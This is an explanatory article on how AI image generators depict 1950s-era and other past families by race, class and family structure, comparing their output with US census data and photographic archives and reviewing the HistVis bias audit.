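# How AI image generators depict families of past decades: race, class and family structure

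## What an image generator has to decide when a prompt names a decade

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is an AI system that produces a picture from a written request called a prompt. An ordinary prompt such as "a family in the 1950s" leaves nearly everything in the picture open. It doesn't specify the country, the family's race, the number of parents or children, or whether a grandmother lives with them. The family might stand outside a new suburban house, a tenement or a farm laborer's cabin, in church clothes or overalls. The picture could look like a black-and-white snapshot, a color slide or a magazine painting.

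A face needs some skin color and a kitchen needs some furniture, so an image generator has to fill in these details when the prompt leaves them out. Researchers who study bias in image generators want to know what the system fills in, how the families it depicts compare with those who lived at the time, and which part of the system is responsible.

A prompt that names a past decade is an era prompt. It is also an under-specified prompt, because it omits attributes that the picture must show. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) uses the second term for requests such as "a happy person" or "a doctor". A generator's default is whatever it shows most often when the prompt leaves an attribute open.

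### How a request becomes a picture

A neural network called a text encoder first converts the prompt into vectors, long lists of numbers that reflect how people used those words in the material the network learned from. Race and country are not separate inputs, and the vectors tend to include associations with whatever usually accompanied the words in that material. Ria Kalluri, a Stanford PhD student who studies the ethics of AI, and her colleagues checked this using doors. According to Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, they found that a model's internal representation of doors with no stated location was closer to its representation of doors from North America than to those of doors from Asia or Africa.

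What happens next depends on the type of model. To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some noise each time. The early passes mostly settle the layout, including how many figures there are and where they stand, and the later ones settle details such as buttons and wallpaper. One prompt can yield many pictures because different starting noise produces a different family.

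Many diffusion systems add a further push, called guidance. At each pass the network makes one noise estimate with the caption, $\epsilon_c$, and one without it, $\epsilon_0$, and the system then uses

$$\epsilon_0 + w(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0), \quad w > 1.$$

Guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect on the image, so pictures match their prompts better but vary less. If the words "family" and "1950s" already tilt the model's estimate towards a white couple with two children, guidance can tilt it further. Researchers call it amplification when a model's output is more skewed than its training data, and guidance is one plausible cause.

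An autoregressive model works more like the language model behind a chatbot. It treats a picture as a sequence of small pieces, called tokens, and predicts them one after another. For a picture with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a prompt $c$, the probability of the whole is

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c).$$

An autoregressive generator builds an image piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and on every piece already in place. Once a father's face has appeared, his children's faces depend on that face as well as on the prompt. OpenAI classes its older DALL·E series as diffusion models and the successor, 4o image generation, as an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT. The two types may overlap. A sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard on which a transformer (the usual architecture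 of language models) passes its output to a diffusion stage, but the diagram comes from a demonstration prompt and is not a specification.

Before generating an image, a system may use a language model to expand the user's request, a step known as prompt rewriting. Roland Meyer, a media scholar at Ruhr University Bochum, thinks DALL·E did this when he asked it for a family. He told Science News Explores that the system changed his prompt, perhaps by adding "Black father" or "Asian mother". This is Meyer's interpretation of his own tests, not OpenAI's account of its product. Such additions are one form of diversity instruction, a hidden instruction or tuning step that makes a generator vary the people it shows.

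Newer systems do more of this preparatory work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that uses reasoning and live web search to develop a basic prompt into a final image. According to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, the model organizes the visual task and gathers information before it draws. When a prompt names a decade, the image can therefore draw on search results, which might be housing statistics from 1955 or a page of nostalgic advertisements.

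OpenAI's safety filters can refuse a request before an image is generated or block a finished image before the user sees it. They enforce content rules by blocking images rather than changing the people in them, so they affect who appears only indirectly. When 4o image generation launched, it could draw a photorealistic child from a text prompt, but OpenAI did not allow edits to uploaded photographs of children. A user could therefore request an invented 1950s family but not edit a real snapshot of one that included children.

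Several things can therefore influence how the people in a picture look. OpenAI trained its 4o models on "the joint distribution of online images and text", so the models learn the skews in what people posted and captioned. Post-training, a later round of tuning on selected material, can shift the result, and OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples at this stage. Prompt rewriting can add a race or a second parent. The user can do the same through personalization settings or a fuller prompt, and the rest is random. Someone who sees only the prompt and the picture cannot tell which of these led to a white father at the head of the table.

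### The systems in use at the end of 2026

OpenAI's current line of image generators is ChatGPT Images, which grew out of 4o image generation. The latest release, Images 2.6, came out on November 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products, but the company gives no figure for how many show families, let alone families of the past.

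Google's image generators are nicknamed Nano Banana, and Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes the models as built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose AI. Google released Nano Banana 3 on December 8, 2026. *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* (Alessio and Segaran, 2026) emphasizes exact edits and characters who stay consistent from one picture to the next. *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the Gemini app can produce up to 10 images at once. A user who sees ten families side by side can notice a default that isn't apparent in a single picture.

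The third line, FLUX, comes from the German company Black Forest Labs. The company's *FLUX 3* (2026) presents a model that learns jointly from images, video and audio, as a step towards "multimodal flow models". Flow models are closely related to diffusion models and learn which way to move a noisy picture so that it becomes a clean one. The company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), dated December 3, describes the newest version. The smaller model announced in its *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) may be more useful for research. It has 5.6 billion parameters and open weights, meaning that anyone can download it, so researchers can run it directly and know that no company has rewritten the prompt.

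Published measurements lag behind the newest models. In 2025, OpenAI tested the race and gender of the people in 4o's pictures. Its system card for Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* contain no such test and concentrate on output that breaks the company's content rules. Academic work also lags. The largest set of era prompts comes from De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), who generated 30,000 pictures for *Synthetic History* with two versions of the older, open Stable Diffusion line and with FLUX.1 Schnell.

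### Defaults, baselines and bias

One picture cannot establish a default. The investigator has to run the same prompt many times and count, often with a face classifier, software that assigns a race and gender category to each face. OpenAI repeated each prompt 20 times and reported two measures. One is the share of prompts that gave more than one value of an attribute, such as more than one race. The other is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the results spread over the categories. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

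$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $k$ is the number of categories and $p_i$ the share of results in category $i$. The two can give very different impressions. Suppose a prompt yields 19 white families and one Black family. It counts as varied on the first measure. With the seven racial categories that OpenAI used, its entropy is only about 0.1.

Representational bias is a systematic gap between how groups appear in generated pictures and a stated baseline, which is the distribution used for comparison, such as a census. The same pictures can be biased relative to one baseline and accurate relative to another. A set of families that is 90% white would be roughly accurate for some countries in 1950 but wildly inaccurate for most of the world.

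OpenAI did not commit to a baseline. The company wrote that its data do not imply a single "correct" balance of characteristics, and that it eventually wants under-specified prompts to produce pictures suited to the user's location. Location might settle which country a 1950s family lives in, but it doesn't help with the decade. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić set a baseline for the past by having a language model estimate which demographics were historically plausible. This works for any period and activity, including those without a census, but the comparison is only as accurate as the language model's knowledge of history.

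Era prompts about families also fall between the two kinds of test that OpenAI ran. The company treated more variety as better for "a doctor", but treated any variety as an error for a historically fixed group such as "the founding fathers". Families in the 1950s varied, so a generator that draws the same one every time is wrong, and so is one that draws an arbitrary mixture. A sensible test needs to compare the images with the actual proportions of different kinds of family in a given country in that decade.

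### Three complaints about pictures of the past

People who object to a generated picture of the 1950s may be making any of three complaints, each of which requires different evidence.

A generated image can misrepresent the past by including an anachronism, such as the smartphone in a 1950s scene that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić show. A set of images can also get proportions wrong, even when each image is plausible on its own. If half the families in a country rented apartments and a generator gave nearly all of them a detached house, the set would be inaccurate even if every house suited the period. Checking for this kind of error requires historical statistics on households, incomes and homes.

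They may instead mean that it is unlike the photographs that survive from the past. Those photographs are a poor sample of past life, because someone had to own a camera or pay a photographer, and someone had to keep the print. Color shows how much the two standards can differ. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić named a decade from the 1910s to the 1950s without specifying a style, monochrome was the most common look in all three models they tested, though its lead in FLUX.1 for the 1950s was too small to be sure of. Such pictures imitate archival photographs well, but they misrepresent a street in 1935, which people would have seen in color.

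Or they may mean that it leaves people out. Kalluri told Science News Explores that none of the generated family pictures in her research seemed to show two mothers or two fathers. Her prompts did not concern past decades, but the same complaint applies there, even if a generator gets the proportions right. Suppose one family in ten belonged to some group, and the generator matched that share exactly. A user who asked for one picture would miss the group nine times in ten. With four independent pictures, the chance of missing it would still be $0.9^4$, or about 66%, so most users would see only families from the majority.

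The obvious way to avoid leaving out a smaller group is to show it more often than it occurred, but this makes the pictures less historically accurate. Google's Gemini did this to an extreme in 2024, when it drew the crew of Apollo 11 as a white man, a Black man and a woman. Someone who wants historical accuracy and someone who wants every group included may both call a generator biased and want opposite changes to it.

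### Why families make a telling case

A generated portrait of a doctor shows one person's race and sex. A family picture shows the race of several related people and their class markers (visible signs of income or status, such as housing, clothes, furniture and cars). It also shows the family structure, which includes the number and sex of the parents, the number of children, and whether grandparents or other relatives live with them.

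In a family picture, unlike a set of separate portraits, the attributes of family members constrain one another. Suppose a rewriting step adds "Black father" to a prompt for an American family in the 1950s but doesn't specify the mother's race. If the generator defaults to a white mother, the picture shows a marriage that many states then prohibited. Such couples existed, but a generator that drew them routinely would misrepresent the decade, even though its count of Black and white faces improved.

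The 1950s also seem to influence pictures of families when the prompt names no decade. Meyer told Science News Explores that generators tend to produce "a strange kind of 1950s middle-class suburbia", and the picture illustrating his remark shows relentlessly cheerful people around a family dinner table. If he is right, adding "in the 1950s" to a prompt for a family may change the picture less than a user expects, because the system would have drawn something similar anyway.

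Pictures like these matter beyond their accuracy because people use past families to judge present ones. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić argue that depictions of history affect cultural memory, collective identity and how people understand social change. They offer this as a reason to study the pictures but do not test it on viewers. If every 1950s household appears white, comfortable and headed by a married couple, a single mother or a grandmother raising children looks like a recent departure from the norm. How misleading that impression is depends on how people in the 1950s lived.

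## What families of past decades were like, and which of them were photographed

In 1950 the U.S. Census Bureau classed 89.5% of Americans as white, and married couples headed 93% of families with children at home. A generated picture of a white couple with their children therefore shows a common kind of American family. But such families made up a smaller share of the country than those two figures suggest, because nearly half of American families had no child under 18 at home. The bureau counts any two or more relatives who share a household as a family, so an elderly couple or two adult sisters would qualify. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Families, by Presence of Own Children Under 18* (2004), married couples with a child under 18 made up 48% of families in 1950, 52% in 1960 and 37% in 1990.

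### The census record

The United States is the best-documented case, but some of its data series start later than 1950. The federal poverty line dates from the 1960s, and official poverty rates go back only to 1959. Figures on children by race begin in 1960. The table uses 1959 and 1960 where no earlier figures exist.

| | About 1950 | 1970 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White share of population | 89.5% | 87.5% | 80.3% |
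| Black share of population | 10.0% | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic share (of any race) | not counted | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| White children with two parents | 90.9% (1960) | 89.5% | 79.0% |
| White children with one parent | 7.1% (1960) | 8.7% | 19.2% |
| Black children with two parents | 67.0% (1960, all nonwhite) | 58.5% | 37.7% |
| Black children with one parent | 21.9% (1960, all nonwhite) | 31.8% | 54.7% |
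| White people below the poverty line | 18.1% (1959) | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| Black people below the poverty line | 55.1% (1959) | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| Homes occupied by their owners | 55% | 63% | 64% |
| People living on farms | 15.3% | 4.8% | 1.9% |

More than half of Black Americans were poor in 1959, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Poverty Status of People by Family Relationship, Race, and Hispanic Origin*, but most poor Americans (28.5 million out of 39.5 million) were white. A set of pictures would therefore get the period wrong if it showed every poor family as Black or every white family as comfortable. Poverty was probably worse in 1950 than in 1959, because median family income, adjusted for prices, rose 40% between 1947 and 1960, according to the Bureau's *Income of Families and Persons in the United States* (1962).

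Family structure also changed at different times for different groups. In 1960, two thirds of nonwhite children lived with two parents, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Living Arrangements of Black Children Under 18 Years Old* (2004), which uses that group as a stand-in for Black children in that year. A majority of Black children still lived with two parents in 1970. Picturing the typical Black family of 1960 as a single mother with children wrongly applies the statistics of 1990 to that year.

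Relatives other than parents played a larger role in nonwhite families. In 1960, 9.5% of nonwhite children lived with relatives but neither parent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Living Arrangements of White Children Under 18 Years Old* (2004) gives a figure of 1.4% for white children. These numbers understate how many children lived with a grandmother, because a child who lived with both a mother and a grandmother is counted as living with one parent.

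The ownership figures cover all homes, including farmhouses and city row houses, so the number of families who had a house in the suburbs was smaller. *Demographic Trends in the 20th Century* (Hobbs and Stoops, 2002) reports that half of the population lived in suburban areas by 2000. In 1950 the share was closer to a quarter.

### Who counted as white

The way the census assigned people to racial categories changed over time. Through 1950, enumerators mostly decided a person's race by looking. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census Statistics on Population Totals by Race, 1790 to 1990*, they usually recorded someone of mixed white and other parentage as the other race. People began to report their own race in 1960, and by 1980 the census relied on self-identification. A face classifier applied to generated pictures is closer to the 1950 method, because it relies only on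 appearance.

Hispanic families are the hardest to count in past censuses. The 1930 census had a separate race category for Mexicans, but the U.S. Census Bureau dropped it in 1940 and moved the people counted under it back into the white total. In 1940 the bureau also recorded that white people whose mother tongue was Spanish made up 1.4% of the population, which it considers a somewhat low estimate of the Hispanic population. The bureau did not try to count all Hispanic people until 1970. Even then, some people in the Midwest and South took the answer "Central or South American" to mean the central or southern United States.

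A Mexican American family in Texas in 1950 was therefore probably counted in the 89.5% recorded as white. If a researcher's classifier has a separate Latino category, the 1950 census has no figure to compare it with. In 1970, the bureau changed the answer to white when someone wrote "Mexican" under "Other race". In 1980 it let such answers stand, and "Other race" rose from about 0.5 million people to 6.8 million. This change accounts for some of the decline in the white share over that decade.

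The census reclassified smaller groups even more often. It could have counted the same Indian immigrant as "Hindu" in 1940, "Other race" in 1950, white in 1970 and "Asian Indian" in 1980.

### One hundred families from 1960

Percentages of people, children and households are hard to compare with a set of family pictures, so it helps to convert them into numbers of families. Suppose someone drew 100 American families at random from 1960, for which the evidence is better than for 1950.

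The U.S. Census Bureau's *Families in the United States* counted 45.1 million families, of which 39.6 million were married couples. In a representative group of 100 of these families, about 52 would be married couples with children under 18 at home, and another 36 would be married couples without. Of the remaining 12, 5 would be single parents with children under 18, nearly always mothers. The other 7 would be combinations such as a widow and her grown son.

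About 18 of the 100 families would be poor. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 45.44 million families in 1960, and its *Poverty Status of Families by Type of Family* lists 8.24 million below the poverty line.

Roughly 90 of the 100 families would have been white in 1960. The census classed 88.6% of people as white that year, but white households were slightly smaller on average, so their share of households was a little higher. In 1970, white people were 87.5% of the population and headed 89% of households, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Majority of Children Live With Two Parents, Census Bureau Reports*. The estimate for 1960 assumes a similar gap.

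For farms the adjustment goes the other way. The share of people living on farms in 1960 was 8.7%, according to the FDIC's *Proportional Size of the U.S. Farming Community, 1900-2000*, a table from the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Farm households were larger than average, with 3.77 people against 3.29 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Households, Married Couples, and Families in the United States*. Dividing by size gives

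$$8.7 \times \frac{3.29}{3.77} \approx 7.6,$$

or about 8 farm families. Not all of them farmed for a living. The USDA's *Farms and Land in Farms* notes that the farm population of 1960 included a considerable number of people who did no farm work. In 1950 there would have been more farm families, perhaps 13 or so, though the definition of a farm resident changed between the two censuses.

A second draw of 100 families would not give exactly the same counts. If a group makes up a share $p$ of all families, the number in a random sample of $n$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For poor families this is about 3.8, so roughly 95% of draws would contain between 10 and 26 of them. Chance could easily explain a set of 100 generated pictures with 13 visibly poor families, but not a set with none.

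Poor families also differed from others in more than income. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, around 6 million families had incomes under $2,000 in 1960, and about 70 percent of them were headed by someone 65 or older, a woman under 65, or a man under 65 on a farm. The survey understated farm incomes because it left out food that families grew and ate. Still, to show a typical poor family of 1960, a picture of a young couple with two children would need different people, not just different clothes and wallpaper.

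### The family on television and in advertisements

*Father Knows Best* (1954–1960) and *Leave It to Beaver* (1957–1963) are the American television comedies that people usually have in mind when they talk about the 1950s family. Each has a white married couple with children, a comfortable house and a father with an office job. At most 52 of the 100 families could fit even the loosest version of this: white, married with children, not poor and not on a farm. If those four characteristics were independent of one another, the number would be

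$$100 \times 0.52 \times 0.90 \times 0.82 \times 0.92 \approx 35.$$

The real figure was probably a little higher, because nonwhite families were more often poor, so the exclusions overlap. It would be lower if the family also had to own a detached suburban house. Families like those on television were therefore a large minority of American families.

Early television was more varied than these two programs suggest. George Lipsitz's *The Meaning of Memory* (1986) examines comedies about urban working-class and immigrant families, including a Jewish family in the Bronx (*The Goldbergs*) and Norwegian immigrants in San Francisco (*Mama*). Most of these comedies were off the air by the end of the 1950s. The suburban comedies continued in reruns, which may be partly why they came to represent the whole decade.

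Advertisers had less reason to show ordinary homes, because they were selling things that many people did not yet have. In *Advertising the American Dream* (1985), Roland Marchand found that advertisements of the 1920s and 1930s regularly placed products in settings well above most readers' means. An archive of old advertisements is therefore a good record of what companies hoped people would want, but not of the homes people had.

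Whether popular images were also whiter than the population depends on what one counts. In *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) used classifiers to estimate the race of the casts of 12,907 American films from 1960 onwards. The estimated white share of roles peaked at 85% in 1996, not in the 1960s as I would have expected.

The classifier had a separate Latinx category, so its white category is best compared with the non-Hispanic white population, which was about 83% of the country in 1970 and 76% in 1990. By this measure, films were much whiter than the country in the 1990s but not in the 1960s and 1970s.

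Representation was less equal in prominence than in number. White men dominated the top three billed roles throughout. In the inside pages of the American edition of *Vogue*, AlDahoul and colleagues found that a white model took up an average of 0.26 megapixels of the scanned page, compared with 0.18 for an Asian model. These figures cover actors and fashion models, so they don't measure how many parents or grandparents a pictured family had.

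### Who took photographs, and who kept them

Family snapshots weren't taken to sell anything, but they are also a biased record. Kodak's Brownie camera cost a dollar in 1900, which many working families could afford, although film and prints cost extra. *Photography: A Middle-brow Art* (1965), a study of amateur photographers in France by the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and his colleagues, found that households with children owned cameras much more often than households without, and that people mostly took pictures on holidays and at celebrations. If Americans behaved similarly, their albums overstate how many families had young children and how often those families dressed up and smiled.

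*Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009), by the communication scholar Lorna Roth, describes how color photo laboratories adjusted skin tones against reference cards that for decades showed a white woman. Darker skin often lost detail, especially when a light-skinned person was in the same picture. Some Black families who did own cameras therefore left prints that show them poorly.

The photographs of the Farm Security Administration (FSA) overrepresent poor rural families, the opposite of the bias in advertising. Starting in 1935, this New Deal agency and its predecessor sent photographers to document rural poverty, and the Library of Congress holds about 175,000 of the black-and-white negatives. Farm people were about a quarter of the population in 1930, but anyone who relied on these photographs would conclude that most American families of the decade were poor and lived on the land.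 The popular contrast between a poor 1930s and a prosperous 1950s is partly real, but it also reflects a change in who was paying the photographers.

The FSA collection includes families that advertisers ignored. In 1942 Gordon Parks photographed Ella Watson, a Black woman who cleaned government offices in Washington, at home with her adopted daughter and three grandchildren. Nicholas Natanson's *The Black Image in the New Deal* (1992) is a history of the agency's many pictures of Black Americans. But in 1937 the head of the photography project, Roy Stryker, advised Dorothea Lange to photograph both Black and white tenant farmers and to emphasize the white ones, because their pictures would be used more widely.

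Lange's best-known photograph, *Migrant Mother* (1936), shows that reading race from a picture is unreliable. Viewers generally took its subject, Florence Owens Thompson, for a white farm worker, but she was Cherokee.

Black families also made their own record. In *Reflections in Black* (2000), the historian of photography Deborah Willis traced Black photographers from 1840 onwards, including those who ran studios where customers went to be portrayed as they wished. The critic bell hooks, who grew up in segregated Kentucky, wrote in her essay *In Our Glory* (1994) about the walls of family photographs in Black Southern homes. She saw these walls as galleries that Black people controlled, at a time when they had little say over how they were shown elsewhere. So a shortage of such pictures in public collections does not show that few people took them.

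Most of these photographs stayed in private houses, and many professional collections reached museums late. Charles "Teenie" Harris photographed Black Pittsburgh for about four decades, but the Carnegie Museum of Art acquired his nearly 80,000 negatives only in 2001. The photographic archive of *Ebony* and *Jet*, the leading magazines for Black readers, went to a group of foundations in 2019. The makers of image generators find most of their training pictures online, and hardly any of such a collection is online until an institution scans it.

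### How the answer changes with the baseline

If 95 of 100 generated "families in the 1950s" are white, the share nearly matches that of the American Northeast, where 94.7% of people were white in 1950. For the United States as a whole, that is about five white families too many.

It is far from accurate for the world as a whole. The 1950 American census counted 151 million people, about 6% of the world's population. More than half of the world's people lived in Asia, most of them in the countryside. A family chosen at random from the whole world would more likely be Asian farmers than any family in the American table, and a prompt that names no country gives no reason to prefer an American family.

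Countries differ in family structure and housing as well as race. Japanese households, for example, averaged about five people until the mid-1950s, and many included grandparents. A picture of a couple with two children in a detached house would therefore misrepresent the typical Japanese family of that time, even if every face were Japanese. Photographs are not a reliable substitute for statistics in Japan either. White models appear on 86% of the *Vogue Japan* covers in the data of AlDahoul and colleagues. The magazine began in 1999, so this isn't evidence about the 1950s, but it is an extreme example of published pictures differing from the population.

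A researcher could instead test how faithfully a generator reproduces surviving photographs, but would have to pick a collection, because nobody has a census of them. A set of generated images of cheerful suburban families would look far too rich compared with the FSA negatives, but might look about right compared with magazine advertisements.

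## Audits of prompts that name a historical period

A researcher can find out what a generator associates with "the 1950s" by changing only the period in a prompt and comparing the results. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić did this for HistVis, a dataset of 30,000 generated pictures that they presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They measured who appeared in the pictures, their visual style, and how often they included something from a later period.

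### The prompts

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić generated pictures with three open models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 Schnell, using the prompt template "A person [activity] in the [time period]". They used 100 activities, five in each of 20 categories such as farming, religion and cooking. The ten periods were the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, plus the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. Each model generated ten pictures of every activity in every period, for a total of 1,000 pictures per period.

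The prompts use activities that people have engaged in for centuries, so that differences between periods would come from the model's associations and not from the rest of the prompt. Some activities are less timeless than others. "Closing a register after a sale" is an odd prompt for the 17th century, and "communicating using a device" is likely to produce a telephone.

The prompt template specifies one person, which limits what HistVis can show about families. Only two of the five prompts in its "family and relationships" category mention a relative: "A person spending time with their family" and "A person embracing their child". The other three involve a friend or a "loved one". HistVis has only ten pictures per model of a whole family in the 1950s, too few to establish a default. A generator that drew white families 90% of the time would still produce only white families in about a third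 of such sets ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

### From faces to percentages

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić labeled the people using FairFace, a face classifier trained on 108,501 photographs balanced across demographic groups. For each face, FairFace gives a gender (male or female) and a race (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino), with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each label. The researchers discarded any face if either confidence was below 0.7. This eliminated 1,221 pictures, about 4% of the total, often because the faces were blurred.

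They then worked out each group's share of the remaining faces in a picture and averaged those shares over the ten pictures for a prompt. Take an invented example. Of ten pictures of a person with their family in the 1950s, eight contain only white faces, one shows a Black family of five, and one shows a couple whom FairFace labels white and East Asian. The white share is

$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 + 1 \times 0.5}{10} = 85\%,$$

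the Black share is 10% and the East Asian share is 5%. Every picture counts equally, so the five Black faces together have the same weight as one white face in a portrait.

The confidence cut could distort pictures of families more than pictures of individuals. It removes a face when the gender is uncertain, even if the race is clear, and small children's faces often show little sign of their sex. If the cut removes many children, the data mostly reflect the race of the adults in each family. The exclusion figures are for whole pictures, so they don't show whether this happened.

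As a check on FairFace, the researchers ran a second classifier, DeepFace, on 5,000 of the pictures. The two agreed on gender for 95.9% of them and on race for 90.8%, after merging FairFace's two East and Southeast Asian categories to match DeepFace's single Asian one. Two classifiers will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one group is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

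$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For race it was 0.83, which is high, and which implies that the classifiers would have agreed on about 46% of the labels by chance.

The two classifiers could agree and both be wrong, because both learned mainly from photographs of real people and may misread an engraving or a grainy monochrome picture in the same way. Errors also matter much more for small groups than for large ones. The two classifiers disagreed about white faces 7% of the time. If a classifier mislabeled 7% of the white faces in a set of 95 white and 5 nonwhite faces, it would wrongly count nearly seven white faces as nonwhite, more than the actual number of nonwhite faces. Errors of this size would make a finding that 4% of the faces are Latino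 unreliable, but they wouldn't change a finding that most are white.

### A baseline from a language model

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for a plausible breakdown by gender and race for each activity and period, to decide how many white faces there should have been. They asked for estimates "based on global historical context" and warned the model against focusing on one region such as Europe.

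If $P_d$ is the share of group $d$ in the pictures and $\hat{P}_d$ is GPT-4o's estimate, the two measures of bias are

$$\text{Over}_d = \max(0, P_d - \hat{P}_d), \qquad \text{Under}_d = \max(0, \hat{P}_d - P_d).$$

Suppose GPT-4o had estimated 30% white, 15% Black and 20% East Asian for the ten invented family pictures. White people would be overrepresented by 55 percentage points, Black people underrepresented by 5 and East Asian people by 15. The other groups, which make up the remaining 35% of the estimate and don't appear in the pictures, would be underrepresented by a combined 35 points.

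The published figures for FLUX.1 have a similar shape. These are for the "family and relationships" prompts, with all the periods averaged together:

| Group | Over (points) | Under (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 61.7 | 0.0 | +61.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.4 | 2.7 | −2.3 |
| Latino | 0.9 | 3.3 | −2.4 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.0 | 8.3 | −8.3 |
| Black | 0.0 | 11.7 | −11.7 |
| East Asian | 4.0 | 18.1 | −14.1 |
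| Indian | 0.0 | 23.0 | −23.0 |

A group can have a figure in both columns if it was too common in some pictures and too rare in others. The columns must have the same total because the actual and estimated shares each add up to 100%. Here both total 67.1 points. In the paper's figures for craftsmanship and labor, the totals differ by 20 points, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

The table doesn't give the share of faces that were white, but arithmetically it must have been at least 61.7%, and GPT-4o's estimate for white people must have averaged no more than 38.3%. If its estimate for the 1950s was close to that average, a random sample of Americans in 1950, 89.5% of whom were white, would have scored as at least about 51 points too white. The measure therefore provides very little information about whether FLUX.1 depicts American families accurately.

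Chance also inflates both measures, because an excess in one prompt can't cancel a shortage in another. If a generator drew men and women equally often, matching the estimate, with one face in each picture, sets of ten pictures would still show men overrepresented by an average of about 6 points, and women by the same amount. Chance can't explain an excess of 60 points, but it could account for a gap of 5 points on a single prompt.

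De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić describe the estimates as a coarse approximation that inherits the language model's biases, and they ran two tests. In one, they repeated the comparison with LLaMA 3.2, a language model from Meta. The results were nearly the same, with white people overrepresented by 62.2 points in family scenes instead of 61.7. This suggests that the findings don't depend heavily on the choice of GPT-4o, but language models learn from much the same text and could share a mistake.

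The other test compared language models' estimates with historical statistics from Our World in Data, a public data platform. This time the researchers asked for shares by continent, because they considered it too reductive to convert countries into races. GPT-4o did best of four models, with an average error of 4.6 points. That average is slightly low because it counts the error for men and the identical error for women separately. The average for the continents alone is about 5.6 points.

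Some of GPT-4o's errors are large relative to the figures it was estimating. Its error for Oceania in the 1950s was 5.9 points. Oceania had well under 1% of the world's people, so GPT-4o must have put its share at several times the true figure. The test also covered only education, farming and work. I would trust these estimates for detecting an extreme skew, which is the use the researchers recommend, but not for deciding whether a family scene should be 25% or 35% white.

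A smaller problem is that the categories given to GPT-4o in the appendix's printed instructions include "Asian" alongside East Asian and Southeast Asian, and omit Latino. Yet the results include a shortage of Latino people, which would be impossible to find without an estimate for them, so the actual procedure must have differed somewhat from the printed one.

### Who appears in which period

White people dominate all three models' images of the earlier periods, and De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found that racial diversity increased only after the 20th century. The images of the 21st century were also closer to GPT-4o's estimates. The generators can therefore depict more varied people, and do so when the prompt names the present century. The prompts use the same activities for every period, so the words that name the period must be affecting who appears.

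The racial mix also varied with the activity in the prompt. In FLUX.1's religious scenes, white people were only about 18 points above the estimate, after subtracting the shortages from the excesses, compared with 62 points in family scenes. Middle Eastern people were 20 points above the estimate in religious scenes. In farming scenes, they were about 12 points above it, and white people were 58 points above. The researchers suspect that such spikes come from correlations in the training data and have little to do with history. If they're right, prompts for a family at prayer and a family at dinner could produce families of different races, even though neither prompt mentions race.

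The gender balance varies widely between models and periods. SD3's pictures of the 1950s show about 700 women to 300 men, while SDXL's of the 17th century show about 70 women to 930 men. By GPT-4o's estimate, FLUX.1's family scenes have 14 points too many women. Its cooking scenes have 14 points too many men, contrary to the housewife stereotype. The appendix's written summary is unreliable on gender because it describes art, farming and craft work as having too many men, while the figures beside it show too few in all three.

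These counts don't show family structure, because FairFace labels each face separately. Two women and a girl might be a mother with two daughters, a three-generation household or a couple with their child. The 700 women in SD3's images of the 1950s could be housewives, office workers or singers.

### Black-and-white decades

Before anyone had measured the pattern, the media scholar Fabian Offert noticed that image generators tie historical periods to particular media. *On the Concept of History (in Foundation Models)* (Offert, 2023) discusses CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to captions, and the generators that depend on it. Offert wrote, polemically, that for such models "the recent past is literally black and white" and the distant past is made of marble. He also described how hard it was to get a color picture of a 1930s fascist parade that didn't resemble early Kodachrome film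 or a colorized photograph.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić turned this observation into a measurement. They trained a classifier on WikiArt, an online art collection, to sort pictures into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs. Photographs with hardly any color went into a separate monochrome class. The classifier was right on 89% of the images they had set aside for testing. Their score for how strongly a model $m$ associates a period $t$ with one style is the share of the most common style:

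$$\text{VSD}(m,t) = \max_s P_m(s \mid t).$$

The table gives the most common style and its share for each decade. The last column shows the results of attempts to change SDXL's default.

| | FLUX.1 | SD3 | SDXL | SDXL, asked for photorealism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | monochrome, 75% | monochrome, 82% | monochrome, 73% | painting, 78% |
| 1930s | monochrome, 77% | monochrome, 79% | monochrome, 73% | painting, 51% |
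| 1950s | monochrome, 50% | monochrome, 54% | monochrome, 66% | illustration, 82% |
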